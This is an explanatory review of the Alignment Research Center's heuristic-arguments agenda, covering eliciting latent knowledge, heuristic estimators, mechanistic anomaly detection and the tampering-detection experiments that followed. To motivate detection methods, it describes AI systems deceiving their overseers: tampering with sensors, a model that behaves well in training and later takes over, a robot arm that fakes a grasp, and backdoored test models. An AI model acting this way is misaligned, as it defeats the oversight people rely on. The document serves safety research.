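# Intermediate results of the Alignment Research Center's heuristic-arguments program

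## Background: hidden knowledge, worst-case reasoning and heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does theoretical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. Since 2022 it has been trying to develop a mathematical theory of heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument supports an estimate of a mathematical quantity without proving it, typically by assuming that two things are independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. ARC hopes that a computer could use such arguments to work out why a neural network behaves as it does, and so detect a network that behaves well for a bad reason. The theory is unfinished and may remain so, but ARC has produced results on a series of smaller problems, which are hard to understand without knowing this larger goal.

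### The diamond in the vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, described an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system uses a predictor, a neural network that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show if the system takes those actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. A person can follow some of these sequences step by step, but many are far too complicated, and people can judge those only by the predicted footage.

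Footage may show a diamond on its pedestal because the diamond is really there, or because the actions replaced it with a fake or fed the camera a false picture. People rate the footage equally highly in each case, so their ratings don't steer the search away from tampering. Yet the predictor must account for the tampering somewhere in its calculations, or it would have predicted the wrong footage. In that sense the network "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training the network to report what it knows in this sense.

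More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues did not want to rely on them because a sophisticated enough plan might defeat every camera. They also disliked the prospect of people installing ever more sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

An obvious alternative is to give the predictor a second output, a "reporter", which answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train it on cases easy enough for them to be sure of the answer. Two different reporters would pass that training. The "direct translator" takes its answer from the predictor's own picture of the situation, while the "human simulator" gives the answer that a person watching the footage would give. These answers are identical wherever people judge correctly, so the training data cannot separate the two reporters. Their answers differ only when a plan is clever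 enough to fool the people watching, which is when an honest answer matters. If anything, the training favors the human simulator, because it also reproduces the mistakes that people make when they label the data.

A related worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training because it is pursuing another aim and expects to act on it later. Mark Xu of ARC told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the standard example is an AI that keeps checking whether it could get away with murder. The answer is always no in training but becomes yes at some point after release. Xu hoped that this problem and the vault problem were less different than people had thought. In both, the outputs still look as good as before, but the process that produces them has changed. More testing helps only if a test happens to include a situation that reveals the change.

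### Methods that must survive the worst case

The systems ARC worried about did not exist in 2021, so it could not test solutions on them. Instead, it played a game on paper in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a possible situation where that method produces a bad reporter. The builder may object that the situation is inconsistent or implausible. If the objection fails, the builder must propose a new method.

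The breaker's situation need not be likely. In the first round, the breaker supposed that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, and that people reason with a different one. Christiano and colleagues agreed that real neural networks are messier, but a network could work partly this way, and their rule was that a method must not fail in any case that could occur. The breaker must still produce a clear failure, in which the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer, and has the information that shows the answer is wrong.

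In a later round, the builder has one person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then labels the footage with what the operator knows. A reporter that copies the watchers' beliefs now fails in training. The breaker answers with a reporter that does the best possible inference using human concepts. It catches every trick a human operator could invent but misses an attack that exploits physics no human understands. The builder then adds AI assistants to extend human understanding. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the standard procedure of adjusting a network's internal numbers to reduce its errors, may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than anything resembling science. The assistants could then need much more computation than the AI they must keep up with. The builder loses this round because ARC wanted a solution that needs only slightly more resources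 than training the unsafe system.

The game applies a worst-case standard, which requires a method to work even if the facts about how advanced AI learns and generalizes turn out to be unfavorable. Christiano and colleagues feared that a method that works on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another. They also chose this standard because researchers can work through simplified cases on paper much faster than they can run experiments. The drawback is that the standard rejects methods that might work perfectly well on the networks people actually build, as well as methods that work most of the time but not always.

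In its 2021 report, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expected to make significant progress by the end of 2022 towards a solution, or at least towards a clear sense of why the problem is hard. By the time of its 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, ARC was no longer pursuing most of the approaches in that report. It had turned to studying the reasons behind a network's outputs, and to a kind of reasoning borrowed from number theory.

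### Estimates without proofs

A twin prime pair is a pair of prime numbers that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Mathematicians believed there are infinitely many such pairs long before anyone could hope to prove it, and they had a good argument. Among the whole numbers up to N, roughly one in ln N is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent events, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)². There would then be about N/(ln N)² twin prime pairs up to N, a number that grows without limit as N grows.

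Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, took this as their model of a heuristic argument. The argument relies on the presumption of independence, the rule that if we know nothing about how two quantities are related, we estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages. They noted that the mathematician Terence Tao had already stated the rule in nearly the same form.

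Such an estimate can always be revised. For example, if x is a prime above 2, then x + 2 is odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Together, all known corrections of this kind raise the twin prime estimate by about 30%. Other revisions can be drastic. The same reasoning gives the same initial estimate for pairs of primes x and x + 1, but noticing that one of the two numbers is always even rules out every pair except 2 and 3.

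Fermat's last theorem is a subtler case. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If we treat "x is a sum of two nth powers" and "x is an nth power" as independent, the chance that any solution exists is 2.8% for n = 4 and 0.14% for n = 5. For n = 3 the same calculation gives 100%, which is wrong. It misses the fact that any large solution of a³ + b³ = c³ would have to be derived from a smaller one, so if there are no small solutions there are none at all. The heuristic argument does better on the similar equation a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, where it predicts infinitely many solutions, very thinly spread. Euler conjectured in 1769 that there were none, and Noam Elkies proved him wrong in 1988. Even a heuristic probability of 100% can therefore be wrong, because it accounts for chance but not for structure that someone has overlooked.

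For many purposes, testing a program on random inputs is better than making a heuristic argument about it. If the program outputs 1 on a thousand random inputs, this is stronger evidence that it nearly always outputs 1 than a heuristic argument would be, because no overlooked consideration can invalidate it. But sampling does not explain why the program outputs 1, and it works just as well on a program scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can read it. Christiano and colleagues called sampling "inductive", since it infers the behavior of untried inputs from tried ones, and called arguments from the program's structure "deductive". They wanted deductive estimators but could not define the difference. Banning randomness does not capture it, because one can choose the sample by a fixed rule that merely looks random. The distinction matters a good deal for deceptive alignment, because there the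 dangerous inputs are the untried ones.

### A program that weighs arguments

ARC wanted to construct a heuristic estimator, an algorithm that takes a quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best estimate of the quantity. The usual notation, G(Y | π), comes from *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024). Y is a formal expression for the quantity, π is the argument or set of arguments, and G stands for "guesser".

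A heuristic estimator is most like a proof checker, which receives a statement and a purported proof and accepts or rejects the proof. Neither looks for arguments itself, so the estimator's output is only as good as the arguments that someone supplies. Unlike the checker, the estimator always returns a number. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no information, the estimator treats all values from 0 to 9 as equally likely for each digit, which gives an average of 4.5 and an estimate of 90. A short calculation proves that the first of the twenty digits is 5, which raises the estimate to 90.5. Once the estimator has received all twenty calculations, it returns the exact sum, 78.

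The 2022 paper proposed logical circuits as the place to study such estimators. A very small one is enough to see the idea. Take three random bits x₁, x₂ and x₃, each equal to 1 with probability 1/2, and let

A = x₁ AND x₂,  B = x₁ AND x₃,  Y = A AND B.

A and B are each 1 with probability 1/4. If the estimator has no argument that relates A to B, it treats them as independent and estimates the probability that Y is 1 as 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because Y is 1 only when all three bits are 1.

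If the estimator is given the argument π that x₁ feeds into both A and B, it can split the calculation by the value of x₁. Half of the time x₁ is 0, and then Y is 0. The other half of the time A is x₂ and B is x₃, and both equal 1 with probability 1/4. So G(Y | π) = 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The estimator still presumes independence, but now between x₂ and x₃, which really are independent. Christiano and colleagues worked through a slightly larger circuit, where treating every gate as independent gave 30/64, nearly twice the true value of 2/8, again because two gates shared an input.

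Anyone could check these circuits by trying all eight inputs. The case for heuristic arguments depends on circuits with far too many inputs to try. Distinguishing a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one of 2⁻⁵¹² by sampling would take about 2²⁵⁶ runs, but for many circuits an argument based on the circuit's structure can do so exponentially faster.

What would make an estimator a reasonable one? The 2022 paper lists six properties, which in the later notation are roughly these:

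- If c is a constant, then G(c | π) = c.
- Estimates add up: G(aX + bY | π) = aG(X | π) + bG(Y | π).
- If there is a proof that Y is at least 0, one can turn it into a heuristic argument that keeps the estimate at or above 0, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
- An irrelevant argument leaves the estimate unchanged.
- So does repeating or reordering the arguments.
- If nothing in π suggests that X and Y are related, then G(XY | π) = G(X | π) × G(Y | π).

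Some simple estimators fail these properties, though each property looks mild on its own. One such estimator accepts only proofs of upper and lower bounds and returns the midpoint. If A and B are each either 0 or 1, and nobody can prove anything more about them, it estimates each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) as 1/2, for a total of 2. But exactly one of the four products equals 1, so the total must be 1. The paper states the properties about irrelevance and independence only informally, without specifying exactly what makes an argument irrelevant or two quantities unrelated.

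Christiano and colleagues chose not to require that every argument improve the estimate. Suppose Y is the sum of three unknown numbers, each +1 or −1, so that the initial estimate is 0. A proof that the first number is +1 moves the estimate to 1. If the other two are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid argument has made the estimate worse. Someone who wants to mislead can choose arguments that do this, and for certain infinite sums can keep driving the estimate up or down forever. Hearing arguments from two opposing sides does not fix the problem. Christiano and colleagues believed that it affects only badly behaved quantities, and wrote that it would call the entire project into question if it affected ordinary ones too.

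The authors knew of no estimator with all six properties. Their best candidate, cumulant propagation, carries averages and correlations forward through a circuit, but it breaks down when only some of the correlations are tracked to save computation. For example, suppose five quantities in a row each have variance 1 and covariance 0.9 with their neighbors. If the other covariances are treated as zero, the variance of the alternating sum comes out as 5 − 7.2 = −2.2, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. For this arrangement there is a sensible way to fill in the missing covariances, which gives about +1, but the authors did not know how to do this in general.

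The paper delivered a definition, a list of requirements and a set of test cases, but left the central problem open. It also offered some evidence that there is something to formalize. The authors sampled from Wikipedia's 105 pages on unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing heuristic argument for more than 75% of the conjectures. They warned against taking the figure too seriously because, without a formal standard, they had to judge for themselves which arguments were convincing.

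A neural network is a very large formula, so a heuristic estimator could in principle apply to it, with Y standing for, say, how often the network produces a harmful output. Christiano and colleagues proposed using heuristic estimators to estimate the rate of failures too rare to turn up in testing and, in the vault example, to distinguish a prediction that the diamond is safe from the same prediction made because of tampering. They saw this as an alternative to interpretability research and formal verification, because a heuristic argument would not have to be understood by people or establish its conclusion with certainty. Interpretability research tries to make networks understandable to people, but this may not be possible for some of them. Formal verification requires proofs, which may be out of reach even for simple facts about small networks.

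### Why explanations have to exist

All of this assumes that such arguments exist. If a network behaved well on a million inputs and no argument explained why, an estimator would have no argument to base its estimate on. ARC therefore relies on the informal no-coincidence principle that every surprising pattern has a short explanation.

The idea comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2023), who asked what mathematicians mean when they call an unproved statement probably true. He answered that they are judging whether a reason for it is likely to exist. On this view, a surprising statement is true only if there is a reason for it. One example is the belief that every digit appears equally often in π. *A computational no coincidence principle*, a post about ARC's work, summarizes the argument that nobody sees any reason for the digits to be uneven, and that unevenness without a reason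 would be an outrageous coincidence.

The history of mathematics gives the principle some support. In 1853 Chebyshev observed that primes leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 slightly more often than remainder 1. Nobody could explain this for decades, until mathematicians found a heuristic argument for it. Christiano and colleagues thought that most well-studied patterns like this now have an adequate explanation, even where a proof is missing. The best candidate they knew of for an exception was the consistency of strong systems of axioms, but they considered it too early to say whether it is one.

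The word "short" matters because whenever a circuit with n input bits outputs 1 on every input, one can prove it by trying all 2ⁿ inputs. That proof is valid but explains almost nothing, because it replaces one surprising fact with 2ⁿ separate facts, each left unexplained. An explanation that long would also be impractical for a network of any substantial size.

The worst-case standard makes the no-coincidence principle hard to do without, because a method that explains most behaviors could still miss the dangerous one. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote in 2024 that every possible behavior has to be open to explanation, and that counterexamples could be obstacles to its approach. In 2023 it stated a version of the principle as a precise conjecture, and *A computational no coincidence principle* describes ARC's belief in that conjecture as "at least partly load-bearing" for its belief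 in the whole agenda. This reliance is a weak point. Gowers restricted the principle to sufficiently natural statements, and a statement about one trained network with billions of learned numbers is not obviously natural. The record of number theory is decent evidence that the principle holds for patterns in the primes, but much weaker evidence that it holds for whatever gradient descent produces.

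### Nearer targets

A theory of this kind would be something like a second formalization of proof, and nobody can predict when one will be found. Progress is also hard to judge, because an estimator might satisfy all six properties and still be unreasonable. A smaller problem with a measurable answer at least lets researchers test whether an idea works.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has pursued several goals in this program. In *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), it returned to the vault example from its work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), aiming to flag outputs that arise in a different way than they did in training. By 2024 it was also trying to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to sample. In 2025 it reorganized its work around predicting a network's outputs more accurately than random sampling can. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that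 this goal was more concrete than the earlier ones and more directly tied to useful applications. According to a later ARC overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the change produced many concrete technical problems, and progress on them clarified the larger plan.

That is a good reason to choose a nearer target, but it leaves open how valuable the target is. A partial result may matter as a step towards the full theory if someone completes it. Its standalone value is the value it would have if nobody ever did. A better method of predicting rare failures would have a good deal of standalone value, since developers could use it without any general account of explanation, while a lemma that matters only inside the finished theory would have very little. The nearer problems differ a lot in this respect, so it is worth assessing each result separately.

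The worst-case standard creates a further difficulty. Researchers simplify a problem to make it tractable, and the simplification may remove the hard part. For example, a detector could catch every form of camera tampering that people know how to stage for a test and still miss an attack that exploits physics no human understands.

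## 2022: Detecting unusual mechanisms as the first nearer target

Mechanistic anomaly detection means flagging an input on which a model's output looks normal but arises for a different reason than it did in training. It resembles ordinary anomaly detection, which a factory can use to catch bad widgets without knowing every way a widget can be bad. The factory knows that the average widget is good, so it can measure each one and hold back any with unusual measurements. Mark Xu explained to Filan that ARC wanted to do something similar with the reasoning inside an AI system, because the outputs may look fine even when the reasoning has gone wrong.

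Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed this in November 2022 as a way of eliciting latent knowledge. The procedure has three steps:

1. Gather trusted cases, in which the model's output looks good and people are confident that nothing is wrong behind the scenes.
2. Find an explanation of why the output looks good on those cases.
3. When the output looks good on a new case, test whether the same explanation covers it. If it doesn't, treat the case as suspect.

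This approach is appealing in large part because nobody has to describe tampering in advance, and ARC worried most about tampering that no human could think of.

### Why the diamond appears on camera

In the vault's trusted cases, the predicted footage shows the diamond and nobody has interfered with anything. The footage follows a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels together form a picture of a diamond, several cameras show the same diamond from different angles, and the picture stays the same from one moment to the next. Why does the predictor produce this pattern?

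One answer is that training pushed the predictor to match reality, where diamonds tend to stay put. Christiano wanted an answer in terms of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its inputs instead. After training, the weights determine what the network does, so it should be possible to explain its behavior without mentioning how it was trained.

The explanation depends on the network. A simple predictor might treat the diamond as a basic object whose properties persist. A more sophisticated one might simulate physics, in which case the explanation is that the cameras pick up light reflected from an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change between frames. ARC wanted to state such explanations as heuristic arguments, though Christiano thought causal scrubbing, Redwood Research's method for testing explanations of a network's behavior, might also work.

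Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same, but the old explanation fails because it relied on the atoms staying where they were. The picture now matches only because the robber studied the diamond and made a fake that reflects light the same way. If the robber tampers with the cameras instead, the explanation fails earlier, because the cameras no longer pick up light from the pedestal.

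Christiano argued that even an atom-for-atom replica would not escape detection. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, whereas here a huge disturbance happened to leave everything as it was. If a robber did find an action that kept the diamond on camera for exactly the normal reason, Christiano thought it plausible to define that action as not stealing the diamond.

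A crude version of the problem has already occurred. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, recalled an OpenAI experiment that rewarded a robot arm for appearing to grasp a ball. The arm learned to place itself in front of the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping the ball.

### The test in terms of a heuristic estimator

In their 2024 paper on heuristic estimators, Christiano and colleagues wrote the procedure as a pair of formulas. Let M be the network and let L(x, M(x)) be its loss on input x, a score that is low when the output looks good. The first task is to find a set of arguments Π that makes

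G(E[L(x, M(x))] | Π)

low, where E is the average over the trusted distribution of inputs. Without any arguments, the estimator G knows nothing about M's structure and should expect M to do as badly as an untrained network. Arguments that describe what training has built into M bring the estimate down. Once the estimate is low, Π explains why M does well.

Then comes a new input x\*, on which M's loss is again low. The estimator calculates

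G(L(x\*, M(x\*)) | Π)

from the old arguments alone. If this is also low, the reasons for M's success in training account for its success on x\*. If it is high, M has succeeded for some reason that Π leaves out, and the detector flags x\*. Running M on x\* would not settle the matter, because we already know that the output looks good. What we want to know is whether the old reasons would have led us to expect it.

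For example, M might be a financial assistant that buys stocks and moves money between accounts. In training it scores well because it makes good investments. On x\* it scores just as well because it has set up a money-laundering scheme that the scoring doesn't detect. An explanation based on good investments gives no reason to expect a good score on x\*, so the detector should flag x\*.

Neyman gave two reasons why it might not be enough to skip the explanation and look for unusual activations, the intermediate values that a network calculates on the way to its output. First, a naive detector treats all directions in the space of activations as equally important, although some affect the model's behavior far more than others. Second, the anomaly may appear only in a more complicated feature, such as the product of three activations. An explanation of why M does well should identify the features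 that matter, and the detector can then look for outliers in those features.

The formulas specify a detector that nobody could build in 2024, because there was no satisfactory G. Christiano and colleagues had noted in 2022 that G would also have to be "deductive", since sampling the outputs would only confirm that they look good.

### Explanations that include tampering

Even if the trusted cases contain no tampering, a good predictor gives it some small probability, so a complete explanation of why the diamond appears on camera may include tampering as a possible cause. The explanation would then cover a real case of tampering, and the detector would miss it.

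Christiano proposed testing the new case against parts of the explanation as well as the whole. He sets a small number ε, larger than the share of the effect that tampering could account for on the trusted cases. A part of the explanation is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the effect on those cases. The detector calculates how much of the new case each plausibly good part explains and uses the lowest figure.

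Suppose the diamond appears safe for four reasons, which account for 50%, 30%, 19.9% and 0.1% of the trusted cases, and the last is tampering. The operators don't know which reason is the bad one, but they are confident that it accounts for less than 0.2% of cases, so they set ε to 0.2%. Any part of the explanation that accounts for at least 99.8% of the effect must include the three common reasons, but it can omit tampering. The detector lets through a new case that arises from a common reason, because every such part explains it. It flags a case that arises from tampering, because the part that omits tampering doesn't explain it.

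This only works if taking a part of an explanation is like picking terms from a sum. If one could choose what a part covers case by case, there would always be a plausibly good part that left out the new case, and the detector would flag everything. The detector will also flag harmless reasons rarer than ε. In Christiano's example, ε is one in a billion and the diamond's appearance depends on a billion equally important kinds of object permanence, so the detector can't distinguish any one of them from tampering. Christiano thought such false alarms could be managed, for instance by making ε smaller. He was more worried about false alarms when the AI protects the diamond in a new but harmless way.

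### A model that waits for its chance

The same test might catch deceptive alignment. Christiano imagined a network trained to predict videos whose real aim is to maximize the number of paperclips in the world. During training, it concludes that it must predict accurately to survive. After release, it deliberately gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion, which it expects to lead to more paperclips.

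Both behaviors may use the same parts of the network, so a detector can't rely on watching for activity in an unfamiliar part. But in training, the answers vary because the network's beliefs about the world vary, while its decision to answer honestly stays fixed. After release, the answers vary with its strategy, so an explanation of the training behavior that treats honesty as fixed would no longer account for them.

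Filan raised a harder case, in which the model has the same plan on every day of training, to play nice until day 50 and then take over. Each day it checks the date and plays nice. Filan asked what would be anomalous on day 50, when the model runs the same check as always. Xu replied that any explanation of the good behavior in training has to include the fact that the check always gives the same result. Otherwise it would not explain why a model with such a plan never took over. On day 50 the result changes and the explanation no longer applies. The detector can flag this without predicting the takeover.

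I find no gap in the logic of this reply, but it needs an explanation detailed enough to include the check.

 A coarser one, on which the model does whatever serves its aims that day, would cover day 50 as well.

Xu thought the problem was easier when new inputs come from the same source as the trusted ones. If there are a million trusted cases, any mechanism that operates much more often than once in a million inputs has probably already appeared among them. The detector can therefore flag every mechanism it hasn't seen before and still raise false alarms only about once in a million inputs. This reasoning no longer holds once the world changes, and even a new calendar year could set off the detector.

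After an alarm, the operators can shut the model down and retrain it on the case that triggered it. Christiano acknowledged that this may not be enough, because even a temporary shutdown could be catastrophic in some settings, and in others people may be unable to judge what the model should have done.

### What has to go right

In reply to a critic, Christiano listed several problems that ARC had to solve, and said that it might fail at any of them:

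- finding a notion of explanation with the right properties;
- determining whether an explanation applies to a particular input;
- limiting the number of partial explanations, so that the detector doesn't flag harmless cases;
- finding explanations of the important behaviors efficiently.

ARC had also bet on one particular notion of explanation, the heuristic argument, and Christiano thought this narrower plan could fail even more easily.

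In late 2022, about a third of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) research went into formalizing heuristic arguments, and another third into using them to detect anomalies. Its work on anomaly detection started with a small case, in which just tracking variances and covariances through the model predicts how much its output varies in training. Several ARC posts then each examined one step of the plan, such as whether one can explain a model's behavior efficiently.

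Finding the explanations looked especially hard, and Christiano thought there was a good chance it would prove impossible. But in the known examples where ARC's methods for finding explanations failed, gradient descent probably couldn't learn an honest reporter either, even from correctly labeled data, in which case every other approach to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) would face the same obstacle. This is a fair defense of the plan against its rivals, but a plan that fails in those examples still doesn't meet the worst-case standard.

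The plan also depends on a philosophical claim. Christiano said roughly that if every small heuristic argument that explains the training behavior also applies to the new input, the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening. So if a model does know about tampering, at least one such argument must stop applying. This is why the detector goes by the plausibly good part that explains the least.

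The critic worried that this merely defines "know" in a convenient way, so that no evidence could count against it. Christiano disagreed, because one can look for counterexamples. The most direct would be a plausible case in which gradient descent produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with the sensors, yet no heuristic argument distinguishes this from the normal case. ARC's plan would then fail, whatever "know" means. If ARC ever had a working detector, it could also test the detector on staged examples of tampering.

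Both replies are reasonable but hard to act on without a definition of a heuristic argument. Until there is one, a defender of the plan can answer any supposed counterexample by saying that the right argument exists but nobody has found it yet. Christiano accepted that the lack of a definition made these checks difficult, but thought some progress was possible without it.

### Safe distillation

Much of the difficulty is that nobody can define "a different reason" exactly. ARC also studied an easier variant, safe distillation, that doesn't need this definition. It involves two models trained on the same task. People trust the slow model, s, even on unfamiliar inputs, but it takes too long to run every time. The fast model, f, gives similar answers in training, but people don't trust it elsewhere. The goal is to work out what s would answer on a new input in about the time it takes to run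 f.

Christiano and colleagues again start with an explanation, this time of why the two models agree. They look for arguments Π that make

G(E[‖f(x) − s(x)‖²] | Π)

low, where the expression inside the average is the squared distance between the two answers. On a new input x\*, the estimator then calculates

G(s(x\*) | Π, computational trace of f on x\*).

The computational trace is the record of everything f computed to reach its answer. If the reason for the agreement still holds, the estimate will be close to f's answer. If f has started to deceive its operators, the trace should show that the reason no longer holds, and the estimate may move away from f's answer. The hope is that f still computes the right answer internally, even when it outputs a different one.

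Having a trusted model makes the problem easier, so ARC could require more of a solution. According to *Research update towards a law of iterated expectations*, a solution would both flag the suspicious input and predict the slow model's answer. The operators would in effect have a fast version of the slow model that was safe to use.

The simplification removes the question of what counts as an anomaly, since s is a program that gives a definite answer for every input. The Alignment Research Center accordingly described safe distillation in 2024 as an option for cases where there is a formal specification of the knowledge to be elicited. The vault example has no such specification. If ARC had a program that could reliably determine whether the diamond was still there, however slowly, it would already have an answer to the question behind ELK and would only need to make the program faster.

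Safe distillation largely assumes away one of the two dangers that ARC set out to address, but it keeps the other, deceptive alignment. The fast model can still match the slow model s throughout training and turn against its operators later, and the detector must still notice this without running s. A solution would be valuable wherever a trusted slow model exists, but would leave open what to do without one.

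### Why ARC started with an application

Anomaly detection gave ARC a way to test definitions of "explanation". A definition that can't be used to tell a real diamond from a fake is the wrong one for ARC's purposes. Christiano expected to alternate between using the application to clarify what an explanation should be and using the improved definition to work on the application.

Detecting unusual mechanisms was also a practical target because researchers could start testing detectors immediately. The models of 2022 did not pose hard instances of ELK, but they did produce the same output through different mechanisms. Christiano suggested three kinds of test.

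The cleanest test uses a backdoor. Someone trains a model to behave normally on ordinary inputs but to output large numbers on a special set of inputs. The detector is given an input that produces a large output and has to determine whether the backdoor caused it. The researchers know the right answer, and they can make the test harder by finalizing the detector before an attacker designs the backdoor.

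A less artificial kind of test uses the ordinary behavior of language models. When a model writes a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly, the model may lack the correct answer, or it may have the answer but predict that the character wouldn't know it. A detector is given many examples of the first kind and has to pick out the second.

The third kind is a small-scale imitation of the vault. One version uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, in which a small pattern called a glider travels diagonally. On a 100 by 100 grid, one sensor sits at position (25, 25) and another at (75, 75). In the training examples, whenever the second sensor fires exactly 200 steps after the first, the same glider has triggered both by traveling from one to the other. The detector must flag cases where two separate gliders produce the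 same timing by coincidence.

These tests leave out the worst case. Christiano expected ELK to be easy in the miniature vaults, because there is little reason for the human simulator to be easier to learn than the direct translator. An ordinary classifier trained on labeled examples should be able to solve them, so they are useful only for checking whether a detector can succeed without labels, by looking at the mechanism instead. Christiano thought a method that could do this was fairly likely to work on harder cases too, but nobody had one to try.

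Christiano also hoped that experiments might produce something practical for large networks, even if it didn't meet ARC's worst-case standard, and that interpretability researchers could use the tests to measure their progress. Most of the proposal's standalone value lies in these uses. The formulas require a heuristic estimator, but anyone can collect trusted cases and ask whether a new output arose in the same way. Researchers soon began experiments on that basis, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) still poses the problem this way. In ARC's 2026 plan, however, anomaly detection is only an optional part.

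## 2023–2025: Anomaly detection tested without a theory of explanations

ARC wanted to detect anomalies by first explaining a model's good behavior. Other researchers skipped the explanation and applied ordinary statistics to the model's activations. Their experiments are the most direct evidence of how useful anomaly detection is on its own. The detectors often worked, but mostly on anomalies that already stood out in the activations.

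### Fake diamonds in Python

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into a test for language models. Each example is a short Python program in which the vault is a list that starts out containing a diamond. A protector and a robber take turns changing things, and then three sensors report the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In one program, the robber replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and the protector has rewritten the other two sensors to always give the readings expected for a diamond. All three sensors therefore indicate that the diamond is still there.

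A detector may learn from trusted programs, which have no sensor tampering, and from a larger set of untrusted programs without being told which ones involve tampering. It must then rank real diamonds above fakes in test programs where every sensor reports a diamond. Its score is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real diamond above a randomly chosen fake. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

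Roger and colleagues built three more datasets with the same structure. One contains stories about an AI that must earn a profit but may deceive its auditor instead. In another, the task is to judge whether a text meets a certain condition, and edits can make the text appear to meet it when it doesn't. The last contains programs that all pass their tests, though some of the programs are wrong. The language models had between 350 million and 7 billion parameters.

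One of the two simple baselines trains the model only on trusted examples, in the hope that it learns to detect the diamond rather than predict the sensor readings. The other trains it to predict the sensor readings on all examples, in the hope that it will be less confident about the fakes.

Roger and colleagues compared these with several techniques, two of which Paul Christiano helped to design. Most of them use a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations. One technique trains a probe on failed tampering. If two sensors report a diamond and the third does not, somebody has probably interfered, so the probe can learn from such cases what interference looks like. Another technique, closer to ordinary anomaly detection, trains a probe to distinguish trusted positive examples from untrusted ones, and relies on the fakes looking stranger than the real diamonds.

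Four techniques beat both baselines on the diamond programs. On the stories, the probe for failed tampering did best but was far from perfect, whereas a probe trained on the true answers was almost perfect. A probe trained only on the trusted stories did worse than guessing, because what it learned there favored the fakes. The probe for failed tampering also beat the baselines on the edited texts. No technique made much progress on the faulty programs, partly because the model could not predict the test results well.

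The two datasets with the weakest results also contain no cases where a failed tampering attempt leaves strong evidence behind. Roger and colleagues were unsure whether this made the datasets unrealistic or exposed a weakness in the techniques. The experiment used fixed examples, so nothing in it was trying to evade the detector. An AI that tampered competently every time would leave few failures to learn from.

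### A detector made from averages and correlations

A simpler detector needs only trusted examples. It records the activations on those examples, fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to them, and flags new activations that lie too far from the center. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)],

where x is the new list of activations, μ is the average on trusted examples, and Σ is the table of their variances and covariances.

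Suppose we record just two activations. On trusted inputs their averages are 3 and 5, each has variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they tend to rise and fall together. Two new inputs arrive:

- Input A gives (5, 7). Both activations are 2 above average, and d² = (4 − 6.4 + 4)/0.36 ≈ 4.4, so d ≈ 2.1.
- Input B gives (5, 3). One is 2 above average and the other 2 below, and d² = (4 + 6.4 + 4)/0.36 = 40, so d ≈ 6.3.

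A and B are both at a straight-line distance of 2.8 from the average, and each activation, taken individually, is as unusual for A as for B. But B doesn't fit the correlation between the activations, so its Mahalanobis distance is three times as large as A's. If the activations follow a Gaussian, a threshold of 3 flags B and raises a false alarm on about 1% of trusted inputs.

A real detector does this with thousands of activations, often at every layer. It uses no information about what the activations do, so a harmless input on an unfamiliar subject may land far from the center, and a dangerous input may land near it.

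Mallen, Brumley and colleagues tested a detector of this kind in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023). They trained 96 models, using eight base models and twelve sets of yes-or-no style questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to use a bad rule when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, the model accepts an answer whose first digit is one too high, such as 31 + 24 = 65.

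Alice and Bob both correctly say that 31 + 24 = 58 is false, but the model reaches their answers by different rules. This is a reasonable small example of a mechanistic anomaly, and the experiment counts every Bob prompt as anomalous whether or not his answer is wrong.

Mallen and colleagues placed a probe at each layer to predict the answer and fitted a Gaussian to the probes' outputs on Alice's easiest questions. They then used the Mahalanobis distance from this Gaussian to separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions. Testing on hard questions matters because people can usually check a model's answers only on the easy ones. With the best kinds of probe, the average AUROC was 0.95. It was close to 1 on most tasks, and lower on questions about capitals, science and authors, where the models had not learned to behave very differently for Bob than for Alice.

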